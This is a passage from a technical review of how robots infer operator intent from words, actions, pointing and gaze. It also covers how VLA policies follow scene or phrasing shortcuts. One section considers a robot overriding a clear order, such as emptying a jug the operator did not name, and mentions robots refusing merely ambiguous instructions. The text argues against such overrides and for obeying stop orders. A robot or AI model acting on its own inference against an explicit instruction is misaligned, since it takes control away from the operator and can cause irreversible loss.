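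*Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) applied this reasoning to whole routes and sequences of actions. One test instruction was "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". The literal listener, a neural network trained to turn directions into actions, walked too far, though it did pass two objects. The pragmatic listener used a second network, trained to describe routes, to score how likely a speaker would be to use those words for each of the literal listener's candidate routes. A speaker who meant the longer route would probably have said "go to the sofa", so the pragmatic listener stopped earlier. Reasoning about the speaker improved accuracy in most of the four sets of tasks, by up to 10 percentage points.

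### How CLIPS combines actions and words

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that infers what an operator means from both their actions and their words. It assumes that the operator has a plan for themselves and the robot, carries out their own part and mentions some of the robot's part aloud.

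CLIPS starts with a list of possible goals, all equally probable. For each goal g, it computes a joint policy π, which gives the probability of each pair of actions by the human (aʰ) and the robot (aʳ) in a state s:

π(aʰ, aʳ | s) ∝ exp(−β · Q(s, aʰ, aʳ))

Q is the estimated cost of reaching the goal if the two take those actions next. As in the previous section's model of movement, β sets how closely people keep to low-cost plans. CLIPS treats β as uncertain and infers it along with the goal.

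To find the likelihood of an utterance, CLIPS runs each joint policy forward a few steps and picks out the notable actions, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door. It forms possible commands from small subsets of these. A language model then estimates how likely a person would be to express each command c in the words u that the operator used. Each pair of goal and policy has a weight w, which CLIPS updates after every step:

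w ← w · P(aʰ | s, π) · Σ P(u | c) · P(c | s, π)

The sum runs over the possible commands, and CLIPS leaves it out when the operator says nothing. CLIPS then rescales the weights to add up to one.

The update leaves out the robot's own actions. If the robot has been standing still and counts that as part of the operator's plan, it will favour goals the operator can reach without help, and so keep standing still.

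Finally, the robot chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the average of Q over all goals and policies, weighted by w. This may not be the best action for the most probable goal. In one test problem, the operator asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors, and one leads to both gems the operator might want. Suppose unlocking this door leaves 8 steps to either gem, while unlocking the other leaves 5 steps to one gem and 15 to the other. If the gems are equally probable, the expected costs are 8 and 10, so the robot should unlock the first door. It should switch to the second door once the probability that the operator wants the gem 5 steps from it exceeds 0.7.

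### Tests of CLIPS

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS in two simulated worlds. In Doors, Keys & Gems, a human and a robot move around a grid to reach one of four coloured gems, which are often behind locked doors that need keys of the same colour. VirtualHome simulates household tasks such as setting a table. In one problem, the human puts out three plates and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the robot has to work out that it should bring three of each.

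The researchers wrote 30 problems for the first world and 25 for the second. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the actions or only the words, and with literal listeners that ignored the human's goal. In the grid world they also tested GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, which received the rules and an image of the final scene. One hundred people each judged 15 of the grid problems.

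| Method | Probability given to true goal, grid | Precision / recall of help, grid | Probability given to true goal, household | Precision / recall of help, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 / 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.59 / 0.96 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 / 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.61 / 0.84 |
| Literal listener (better version in grid) | n/a | 0.65 / 0.54 | n/a | 0.64 / 0.70 |
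| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 / 0.37 | n/a | n/a |
| Human judges | 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.85 | n/a | n/a |

Precision is the share of the chosen forms of help that were right, and recall is the share of the right ones that the method chose. Some problems do not contain enough information to identify the true goal, so no method could give it an average probability of 1. In the grid world, the other automated methods whose plans the researchers measured took 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps as CLIPS to reach the goal. The probabilities CLIPS assigned to possible goals correlated at 0.93 with the average human judgment.

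The results show that words and actions together identify the goal much better than either does alone. But CLIPS had advantages that a robot in a kitchen would lack: an exact description of the world, a complete list of goals, and a simulated human who followed the kind of joint plan CLIPS assumes. Most of the difficulty came from instructions that left something out. In one problem, the human asks for a red key but needs two to reach the gem, and CLIPS fetches both. The human never names the wrong object in the six problems that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate, so those problems provide little evidence about a conflict like the one over the jugs.

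### Later systems

Two later systems address some of these limits. BALI, the method in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), does not need a fixed list of goals. In its cooking example, a person says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and starts boiling water, so the robot fetches pasta. When several pasta dishes remain possible, it asks whether the person wants red or white sauce. CLIPS cannot ask questions, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that such assistants could eventually do so.

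The system in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) keeps a list of goals but replaces the planner with a language model. The model predicts what a person would do under each goal, compares the predictions with what the person did, and updates its belief about the goal as new actions and messages arrive. The person and the robot see the same construction from different sides.

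Language models still have trouble with this kind of inference when they have to do all of it themselves. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 400 episodes of HandMeThat v2, a text benchmark in which a person does some housework and then asks a robot for an object. The text lists every relevant object and its properties, so the robot does not need vision. GPT-5, prompted to infer the person's goal before choosing an action, found the right object in 81% of episodes with literal requests. Its success rate fell to 18% when it had to infer the goal from the person's earlier actions, 8% when it also had to reason about the choice of words, and 7% when the request remained partly ambiguous even with all that information.

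Giving the models generated pictures and descriptions of each step made no significant difference, which suggests that they did not lack detail about the scene. Low scores on the most ambiguous requests are unsurprising, because the models had one attempt at each episode and could not ask the person questions. The drop from 81% to 18% is harder to explain this way, because the earlier actions are supposed to make clear what the person means. However, GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

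### How often operators misspeak

In the jug example, the decision depends on whether operators name the wrong side 3% or about 14% of the time. Evidence supports rates close to both, but it comes from different tasks.

The higher figure comes from a 2002 memory study in which people misremembered an object's location in roughly one of every seven trials. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of instructions that send a robot to find missing objects, cites this study. The rate is a reasonable starting estimate for an operator who sends a robot to fetch a plate from another room, but it is probably too high for one who can see both jugs.

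Thaler, Parschau and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding never events*, measured left-right confusion more directly. They had 108 people walk around a life-sized medical training doll and touch the body part that a recorded voice named, such as the left knee. The doll lay on its back, its front or either side. The mean error rates were 2.27 for men and 3.07 for women (apparently percentages), a difference that was not statistically significant. If operators confused left and right 3% of the time, "the left one" would be enough to overturn the robot's belief that the operator meant the coffee. But the participants were following commands about someone else's left and right, and operators giving commands about objects in front of them may make mistakes at a different rate.

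People's error rates also vary widely around the average. Several of Thaler and colleagues' participants made far more errors than the rest, and in an earlier study they cite, 14.2% of people said they often confused left and right. A robot could try to set a separate error rate for each operator, but a questionnaire would be a poor way to estimate it. People's ratings of their own confusion did not predict their errors with the doll, and neither did their errors on two standard tests once the researchers analysed all the measures together. Recording the operator's corrections during real work would be more useful.

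Some mistakes are also more likely than others. *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2024) sorts errors in directions by what people confuse, such as opposites like left and right, or things often found together, like a bedroom and the bathroom next to it. *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (2017) reports real mistakes in commands that people wrote for a simulated robot, including one that sent a chair to the green room when the person had been shown the blue one. An operator who wants the coffee is therefore much less likely to say "the stock" by mistake than "the left one". If someone who wants the coffee says "the stock" with probability 0.002, and someone who wants the stock says it with probability 0.6, hearing "the stock" raises the robot's belief that the operator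 wants the stock from 0.14 to 0.98.

### When "left" is correct from another viewpoint

An operator can also say "left" correctly from their own viewpoint and mean the jug on the robot's right. In *Spatial references and perspective in natural language instructions for collaborative manipulation*, Li, Scalise and colleagues (2016) found that only about 42% of instructions contained spatial references that did not depend on a viewpoint. People's accuracy in carrying out the instructions was strongly related to the perspective the speaker used.

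In *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities*, most users treated the direction the simulated robot faced as south, but some called it north, as if from the robot's perspective. The system, trained on this inconsistent language, misread 31.25% of "north" commands as "south". This error rate does not measure how often people adopt the other viewpoint, but it shows that differences in viewpoint can cause far more trouble than slips of the tongue.

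Suppose the operator now stands across the counter, facing the robot, and there is a 0.3 probability that they mean their own left. The likelihood of "the left one" becomes 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.02 ≈ 0.43 if they want the stock and 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.19 if they want the coffee. The robot's belief that they want the stock rises only from 0.14 to 0.26, so it should still expect them to want the coffee, even though they rarely misspeak.

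People also change viewpoint during a conversation. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) describes two players working out what "right" means. One demonstrates by moving, and the other agrees to use that player's viewpoint. But the first player has meanwhile switched to the second player's viewpoint, and goes the wrong way when next told "left". A robot that never revises the viewpoint it first assigns to an operator would fail in the same way. In *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024) collected 2,970 descriptions of objects by people whose listeners saw the scene from another position, and recorded what the listeners understood. Designers could use data like these to estimate how often speakers use each viewpoint.

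### Operators who do not follow a plan

CLIPS assumes that the operator is working towards one goal, has a sensible plan for both themselves and the robot, and says things that help the robot do its part. Real operators may be thinking aloud, trying out the controls or unaware of what the robot can do. Letting β vary helps with operators who plan badly, because a low β makes inefficient actions less surprising, but not with those who have no plan for the robot.

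Operators also change their minds. CLIPS treats the goal as fixed, so in the kitchen it would give the earlier steering towards the coffee full weight. But "the left one" could be a correction. If there is a 10% chance that the operator has switched goals since steering, the robot's belief that the operator wants the stock is 0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.1 ≈ 0.21 before it hears the phrase. Even with the higher mistake probability of 0.10, the phrase raises that belief to 0.62. The more likely a change of mind is, the more weight the robot should give the latest evidence, which is often what the operator has just said.

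Whether the operator speaks may also be evidence of their goal. If the robot is already moving towards the coffee the operator wants, the operator has little reason to say anything. CLIPS doesn't account for this because it gives the operator the same probability of speaking whatever the goal. A better model would make speech more likely when the robot seems to be getting something wrong. This matters most for unusual requests, such as pouring away fresh stock, because people have more reason to explain what they want when others are unlikely to guess it.

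### Likelihoods that come from a language model

In CLIPS, the probability that the operator misspoke depends on how much probability the language model assigns to "the blue key" when the intended command was to hand over the red one, rather than on a value someone sets directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose older base models, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions, partly because they spread their probability more widely. This choice affects how easily context can outweigh the operator's words, since a robot whose model assigns almost no probability to odd phrasing will interpret commands almost literally.

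An error that affects every goal equally does no harm. If the model rates a phrase ten times too improbable under both goals, the ratio stays the same. The danger is a model that exaggerates or understates the difference between goals. Fried and colleagues warn that their networks' scores may be unreliable for pairs of routes and descriptions unlike those in training. They therefore also tried a combined score,

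P(words | actions)^λ · P(actions | words)^(1−λ)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the pragmatic score counts compared with the literal one.

A designer could also raise the likelihoods in Bayes' rule to a power below 1 to make the robot less confident in them. With a power of 0.5, the ratio of 30 for "the left one" shrinks to about 5.5, and the belief in the stock falls from 0.83 to 0.47. The robot would then no longer follow the words, so this adjustment is not always cautious. The designer would need to check it against recordings in which the operator's goal is known.

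Designers can also help a robot tolerate some mistakes by letting it learn from the results of following instructions. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), a robot learned what a teacher's signals meant while learning from feedback on its actions. It still did better than a baseline when up to 30% of the signals were wrong. Those errors were random, however. If a person consistently uses the opposite viewpoint, the robot might learn the resulting pattern of errors as correct.

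### Overriding clear orders

If a robot can conclude that an operator did not mean what they said, it can also disobey a clear order. An operator who does want the stock poured away would find this infuriating, and repeating "the left one" might not help if the robot treated the repetition as the same mistake. Su and colleagues raise a related concern that robots able to reject instructions may stop or refuse when an instruction is only ambiguous. They recommend that robots estimate their uncertainty and be able to ask for clarification.

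Part of the answer is that people seldom misstate clear orders. By the rule above, context can outweigh an order only if it makes the named goal less probable than a mistake. This safeguard depends on the accuracy of the robot's estimates. A robot that had seen many operators throw out old coffee and none throw out fresh stock might assign a prior of 0.001 to the operator wanting the stock thrown out. Hearing "the stock" would then raise that probability to only about 0.23.

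It therefore makes sense to limit what a robot does based on inference alone. It can safely use context to fill in what an instruction leaves out, as when CLIPS works out which of three red keys the human needs. Fetching a second key that the human did not ask for goes further, but it still serves the request and is easy to undo. Emptying the right-hand jug after the operator has said "the left one" contradicts the request, and the operator cannot get the contents back. When a robot doubts an instruction in a case like this, it can check with the operator. *I2EDL* (2024) describes a navigation system that compares the instruction with what the robot has seen along the way, identifies the word most likely to be wrong and asks the user whether it is correct. The kitchen robot could ask, "The left one is the stock. Should I empty it?"

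The robot should obey an order to stop without applying this inference, regardless of how confident it is about what the operator wants. Stopping a slow-moving arm by mistake usually wastes a few seconds, while ignoring a real order to stop could injure someone.

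## Using gaze and pointing to identify what the operator means

When an operator in a kitchen with several jugs says "empty that one", the robot has to work out which jug they mean. A person would check where the operator was pointing or looking. A robot can do the same if it can measure the direction of the operator's arm or eyes.

### From a direction to a probability

The robot can measure pointing with its own depth camera, which records the distance to each part of the scene. Software that detects body joints can then use these distances to locate the operator's eyes, wrist and fingertip in three dimensions. The pointing ray is a line through two of these points, extended into the room.

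Measuring gaze usually requires a headset or glasses that track the wearer's eyes and film the scene ahead. The device locates the gaze at a point in the operator's view, and the robot has to find the same point in its own view. The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes an assembly system in which a QR code gives the headset and the robot a shared coordinate frame. Other systems match objects in the two images by their appearance.

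The robot then measures the angle θ between the ray and the direction to each object. He, Tellex and Liu (2026), in *LEGS-POMDP*, turn this angle into a likelihood:

P(pointing | object) ∝ exp(−θ² / 2σ²)

The number σ sets how much error the robot allows for, both in people's aim and in its own measurements. As with steering and speech, the robot multiplies this likelihood by the probability it already gives each object, then rescales the results so they sum to one.

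Suppose the operator stands 2 metres from the jugs, which are 35 centimetres apart, so the directions to them differ by about 10°. The ray passes 2° from the stock jug and 8° from the coffee jug, and lands on a sponge between them. The robot starts with probabilities based on the operator's words and on what people usually pour away: 0.69 for the coffee jug, 0.30 for the stock jug and 0.01 for the sponge.

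| Object | Angle from ray | Before pointing | Likelihood, σ = 5° | Belief, σ = 5° | Likelihood, σ = 14° | Belief, σ = 14° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee jug | 8° | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Stock jug | 2° | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Sponge | 0° | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The sponge fits the ray best, but people don't empty sponges, so the robot has to choose between the jugs, and that choice depends on σ. He and colleagues measured pointing errors on a public dataset of 4,221 instances of people pointing at and describing something. A line from the eye to the wrist missed the target by 24.4° on average, and a line from the shoulder to the wrist missed by 17.0°. Averaging several such lines reduced the error to 14.4°. A robot that relied on rays like these with a σ of 5° would be far too confident.

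### Estimating the error for each object

*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) calculates the expected pointing error separately for each object. It assumes that people misjudge a target's direction by about 2.5° and its distance by 4%, and calculates how much those mistakes would change the finger's direction for a target at the object's position. This error is larger for objects close to the fingertip. The method then adds the hand detector's error.

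For the words, MIGU uses a VLM, GPT-5.6 Sol, which draws a box around each object that could fit the instruction and gives it a confidence score c between 0 and 1. The belief in object h is then

b(h) ∝ c(h) · max P(pointing | x)

where the maximum runs over the visible points x on the object. The confidence score takes the place of the prior in Bayes' rule. Lu and colleagues did not calibrate it, so a belief of 0.8 does not mean that the robot is right 80% of the time.

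In tests on 100 real scenes with targets up to 3 metres away, MIGU chose the right object 83% of the time, compared with 51% using pointing alone and 46% using words alone. A simpler pointing model, based on each object's distance from the ray, reached 76% when combined with the same words. Most of the improvement comes from using both signals, and a smaller part from MIGU's more careful pointing geometry. The tests included scenes with unclear words, unclear pointing or both, so either signal alone would probably score higher in an ordinary kitchen.

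On a wheeled humanoid robot, MIGU led to a successful plan in 83.3% of 24 trials, compared with 45.8% using words alone and 41.7% using pointing alone. In one trial, two bottles had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41, and the robot asked which one the person meant. Allowing one yes-or-no question raised the success rate to 91.7%, a gain of two trials.

### Updating the belief during a search

MIGU makes one decision from one gesture, whereas LEGS-POMDP keeps updating its belief while the robot searches. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a planning problem in which the robot cannot observe everything that matters, so it plans from a belief, which here assigns a probability to each place the target could be. At each step the robot moves, looks again or declares that it has found the target. After looking, it multiplies the belief by likelihoods from its camera, the gesture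 and the words, each raised to a power that sets its weight.

He and colleagues ran simulated searches on grids of up to 20 by 20 squares. The robot found the target in 48% of runs with no instruction, 62% with pointing, 71% with words and 89% with both. Success fell to 17% when the simulated person pointed at the wrong place, 9% when the words were wrong and 2% when words and gesture conflicted. A misleading signal was much worse than none, which is a reason to choose a large σ and leave some probability on objects that don't match the description.

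The team also measured how the robot's uncertainty, measured as entropy, changed as it took ten looks without moving at a scene with five objects, including three identical red cups. Entropy fell by 60.8% with words and pointing together, 40.6% with pointing alone and 34.2% with words alone. A fall in entropy does not show that the robot settled on the right cup. Ten looks at an arm that stays still also provide much less evidence than ten separate gestures.

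### How pointing and gaze compare

Bovo, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2025) compared gaze and pointing in *Augmenting speech transcripts of VR recordings with gaze, pointing, and visual context*. They recorded six pairs of people discussing the design of a virtual apartment, then examined remarks such as "I like this" that did not name the object. Speakers pointed at something during 46.4% of these references, while the headset recorded them looking at something during 99.4%. Pointing identified the right object more often (95% confidence interval 93% to 98%) than gaze did (67% to 77%). Their software therefore uses pointing when the speaker points and gaze otherwise.

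The participants pointed with a virtual laser, so they could see where it landed and correct their aim. The software also detected exactly which object the beam hit. An outstretched arm in a real kitchen gives a much rougher direction, as the errors of 14° to 24° show.

Gaze can mislead a robot because people look at many things they don't want. An operator may glance at the robot to see whether it is listening, at the sink where the liquid will go, or at the coffee jug to make sure it isn't the stock. Bovo and colleagues filter out passing glances by counting only fixations, in which the gaze stays within half a degree for at least 100 milliseconds. G-VOILA, a system covered in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, favours long fixations close to when the person starts to ask a question, but neither filter would remove a long look at the wrong jug.

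Suppose that when an operator wants one of two jugs, 72% of their fixations on the jugs fall on that one and 28% on the other. One fixation on the stock jug is then 2.6 times as likely if they want the stock as if they want the coffee. If the robot treats three such fixations as independent, the ratio becomes 17, enough to raise its belief that they want the stock from 0.5 to 0.94. But the fixations may not be independent, because an operator who is checking the stock jug before asking for the coffee may look at it three times in a row.

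### Feeding gaze into the policy

In the systems above, gaze or pointing selects an object and other software decides how the robot moves. *Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan et al., 2026) takes a similar approach for assistive care, using a VLM to infer a goal from gaze and choose a suitable robot skill. *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li et al., 2026) instead gives the gaze information directly to a VLA.

The operator wears Meta's Aria glasses and says a keyword while looking at the target. The software cuts out the object at the gaze point in the image from the glasses and computes a numerical description of its appearance. It then selects the object in the robot's image whose description is most similar and tracks it until the next keyword, so the operator can look elsewhere.

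The team built the policy on an existing VLA called GR00T N1.5. The policy receives information about the selected object in two forms. The software outlines the object in the robot's camera image, adding a bright spot at the gaze point if the task depends on which part to touch. It also encodes the object's position and appearance as a vector, the "gaze token", and sends it directly to the component that generates movements. The written instruction can then be as general as "hand over the outlined object". For training, the researchers marked the targets on recorded demonstrations, so nobody needed to wear glasses while collecting the demonstrations.

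Zuo and colleagues tested the policy on 16 tasks with a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. In ten, the robot had to choose the right object from similar ones, and sometimes the right place to put it. In five, it had to target the right part of an object, such as the handle or head of a hammer. In the remaining task, the operator changed targets midway. They compared Gaze2Act with plain GR00T and with two methods, RoboGround and ControlVLA, that find the target from a description and mark it for the policy. All used the same underlying VLA and demonstrations, and the baselines received the most specific description available.

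| Method | Reached for intended object | Completed object tasks | Completed part tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GR00T | 33.6% | 24.2% | 21.2% |
| RoboGround | 60.6% | 44.6% | 29.6% |
| ControlVLA | 68.0% | 46.4% | 31.6% |
| Gaze2Act | 93.0% | 89.0% | 72.4% |

These are averages over 50 trials of each task. For part tasks, Gaze2Act reached for the intended part 80.4% of the time.

Gaze did not help everywhere. When the robot had to choose between familiar patterned cups, RoboGround reached for the right one in 96% of trials and Gaze2Act in 92%. With bread, RoboGround chose correctly in 36% of trials and Gaze2Act in 98%. The competing systems' instructions named a croissant or a cream bun, so the words were clear, but the robot mostly failed to connect them to the right object. A better object detector might close much of that gap without any glasses.

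Both ways of providing gaze information improved the robot's success rate. In a separate test of putting bread in a bowl, the robot succeeded in 17 of 60 trials with neither, 34 with the outline, 40 with the gaze token and 55 with both. Changing targets during a movement remained difficult, with Gaze2Act succeeding in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 5 for ControlVLA and 4 for RoboGround.

Matching by appearance would work poorly for the two jugs, because they have the same shape and the difference is inside them. Zuo and colleagues tested similar objects, but people could still tell them apart by colour, pattern or type. For identical objects, a shared coordinate frame would be safer. Zuo and colleagues also warn that matching may become unstable if something blocks the view, the operator's head moves quickly or the two viewpoints differ greatly.

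### Isolating the effect of gaze

Eye-tracking glasses record both the operator's view and their gaze, and either could explain an improvement. In *HEIR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately. Their dataset contains 1,836 spoken requests from 17 people wearing eye-tracking glasses, and recordings of a two-armed mobile robot carrying out each request while another person steered it.

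The researchers tested how often a VLM, Gemma-4-31B, correctly located the requested objects when given different inputs. It located 20.5% of them from the words alone, 54.9% with the robot's view added and 71.1% with the operator's view as well. Marking the measured gaze on the operator's images raised this to 77.7%. People tend to turn their heads towards what interests them, so the researchers also tried a marker fixed at the centre of the image to represent head direction, which gave 71.4%. Measured gaze therefore added 6.3 percentage points beyond head direction. For three other models, it added between 1.8 and 9.2 points.

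Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the models the operator's view. The smaller gain from gaze may be overstated, because participants looked towards the relevant objects and places when making requests. Annotators also used the gaze recordings to decide what each request meant, which could favour models that received them.

Some individual cases show a larger effect. A participant asked the robot to "bring me that thing" when a glasses case and a bottle of water were on the same table. The robot grasped the wrong object without gaze but identified the right one with it. In another case, a participant asked for "the doll" while the robot faced away from two dolls, one on a sofa and one on a cabinet. The model correctly chose the sofa in four of six attempts without gaze, and did so consistently with gaze.

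These cases come from only a few trials, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as qualitative. With gaze, the complete system fulfilled 5 of 27 requests from start to finish. Errors in planning, navigation and grasping accumulated, so the system often failed even when it had identified the object the person meant.

### Objects outside the robot's view

Gaze2Act's matching step returns the most similar object in the robot's image, even when the intended object isn't there. A map of the home can prevent this mistake. In *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025), a robot explored a room and recorded the positions of 114 objects in advance. When someone speaks from outside the robot's view, the paper's system, MIEL, uses microphones to estimate the direction of the voice so that the robot can turn and see where the person is pointing.

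For every object on the map, MIEL multiplies three probabilities, based on the operator's description, the pointing direction and the word used for "that". This word is useful in Japanese, which has different words for things near the speaker, near the listener and far from both. If it is still unclear which of the best candidates the operator means, the robot asks one question.

For requests as bare as "Bring me that", MIEL identified the right object in 37% of 30 cases when it could ask a question and 13% when it couldn't. People standing in the robot's place got 93% right if they could ask and 67% if they couldn't. Oyama and colleagues suggest that the people may also have used the speaker's gaze. The researchers ran the system on data collected beforehand and assumed that the robot would successfully turn and detect the person whenever it had located the voice. The map goes out of date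 when someone moves an object.

### The burden of wearing a camera

A robot with a depth camera can observe pointing without extra equipment. The gaze tracking in Gaze2Act and HEIR requires glasses that the operator has to buy, charge and remember to wear. The glasses' clock must also stay synchronized with the robot's. In HEIR's recordings, the two clocks drifted apart by about 4 seconds in 10 minutes before correction. With an error that large, the robot could match the word "that" with a glance at something else.

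Glasses also film other people, including in rooms the robot never enters. *Beyond Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of more than 15,000 images of pointing as seen by the wearer, some real and some generated or edited with AI. People make up 47.1% of the labelled targets. The team obtained written consent from participants, removed identifying information and restricted access to approved researchers, but a visitor to an operator's kitchen may not know that the glasses are recording. A designer could reduce this exposure by processing the video on the glasses and sending the robot only the selected object's position, although a robot that matches objects by appearance would also need an image or description of the object.

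## When a policy follows the scene or the phrasing instead of the meaning

Once a robot has inferred what the operator wants, its policy still has to carry it out correctly. In the bread tests with Gaze2Act, the competing systems often reached for the wrong item even though the instruction named the right one. Policies that score above 90% on standard tests can make similar mistakes, even when the instruction is clear and they were trained on the task.

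Researchers have found three causes of such mistakes. Some policies do the task that usually goes with the scene, whatever the instruction. Others go to the place where the named object was during training, even if it has moved. A policy may also carry out a request in one wording and fail when the operator rephrases it.

### How imitation can make the words redundant

Suppose 100 training recordings show the two jugs by the sink, and people emptied the coffee jug in 50 and the stock jug in the other 50. A policy that ignored the instruction could do no better than give each jug a probability of 0.5. Counting only the choice of jug, its loss under the imitation formula would be −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69 per recording, and using the words could reduce that to zero. If people emptied the coffee jug in 99 of the recordings, a policy that always gave coffee a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss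 of only 0.056, so training would do far less to make it use the words. If they emptied the coffee jug every time, a policy could reach zero loss without using the words.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this with Bayes' rule:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) · p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

Here v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The term p(a | v) is the probability of the action given the image alone. The fraction measures how much more probable the instruction becomes once the action is known. If each scene in the training data comes with only one instruction, the image alone determines the instruction. The fraction is then 1, and a policy that ignores the words fits the data as well as one that uses them.

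The words can improve the prediction of the action by at most H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. In the three versions of the jug example, this limit is 0.69, 0.056 and 0.

To see the extent of this problem in existing data, Lian and colleagues trained a policy on images alone. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, it succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) lists how many tasks share a scene in LIBERO's suites, and these counts explain the results.

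| LIBERO suite | Tasks per scene | Success, images only | Success, images and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | One | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Spatial | One | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Long | One in eight scenes, two in the ninth | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | Ten | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The 9.8% on Goal is about what a robot would score by picking one of the ten tasks at random.

These figures show that a policy can often succeed without instructions, but not that a policy trained with instructions ignores them. In another of Lian and colleagues' tests, with real-robot training data and unfamiliar simulated scenes, the image-only policy almost never succeeded, while the same model trained with instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time. That model had probably learned to use the instructions in some way. A more direct test is to change the instruction or move the object and record where the robot goes.

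### The usual target or the remembered place

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran both tests on six VLAs. It used five LIBERO-Object tasks, in which a robot arm must put a named grocery item in a basket, and recorded where the gripper first closed. One test swapped the requested item with another and kept the instruction. The other kept the scene and asked for a different item in it. This newly requested item was not where it had been in its own training recordings, so the gripper's position showed whether the policy was following the scene, a memory of those recordings or the current image.

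| Policy | Item moved: went to its old place | Item moved: reached it | New item requested: went to scene's usual target | New item requested: went to that item's old place | New item requested: reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 0% | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 99.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
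| π0 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 60.5% | 21% | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went to the same place regardless of the instruction, and SmolVLA usually did too. Zhang and colleagues call this a scene shortcut. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) describes the same behaviour in an earlier test, where a policy told to pick up the butter picked up the alphabet soup, the target in the scene's original task.

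The three π models, from the company Physical Intelligence, did respond to a new instruction, but they moved the robot to where the requested item had stood in training, which is an instruction shortcut. If the stock jug stood on the left in every training recording and someone then swapped it with the coffee jug, such a robot, told to "empty the stock jug", would go left and pour away the coffee.

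π0.5 had often located the moved object and still reached for the old place. Zhang and colleagues measured its attention, the weights that set how much each part of the model's input draws on the others. The object's name drew on the part of the image showing the moved object 6.4 times as strongly as on an average part. For π0 the figure was 0.79.

In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movement directly or through the image, where the name is tied to a visible object. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn in 200 episodes with moved objects. They counted a reach only if the object was not in another task's usual place. The unmodified policy reached the object 29 times. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. When every object was in its usual place, the policy still reached the named object in 199 of 200 episodes with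 the direct route blocked. Training therefore did little to favor the route through the image, which is the one that works after an object moves.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports similar shortcuts in a simulated coffee-making task with one object above another. The robot had seen all the objects and positions in training, but the test combined them in new ways. Choosing at random would be right 50% of the time.

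| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

A policy that had learned nothing about "red" would be right about half the time. GR00T-N1.6 was right only 5% of the time, so the word reliably sent the arm the wrong way. In training, "red" had accompanied a downward movement, but in the test the red object was on top. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction, so a test that used only "top" and "red" would have made it look nearly perfect.

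The same shortcuts can affect the order of a task. The paper's policies learned to pack a burger and then either fries or a drink. When told to pack fries and then a drink, they tended to start with the burger, as in every training recording.

### One meaning, different wordings

In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) looked for pairs of instructions that meant the same thing and differed by a single edit, but had significantly different success rates. π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in 100% of trials when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". It also succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" but only 6% of the time with "turn on the stove". Changing "plate" to "dish" lowered the success rate by 56 percentage points for π0.5 and by 19 for π0. In one case, changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 points.

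Adding detail to the instruction did not reliably help. Describing an eggplant as purple raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

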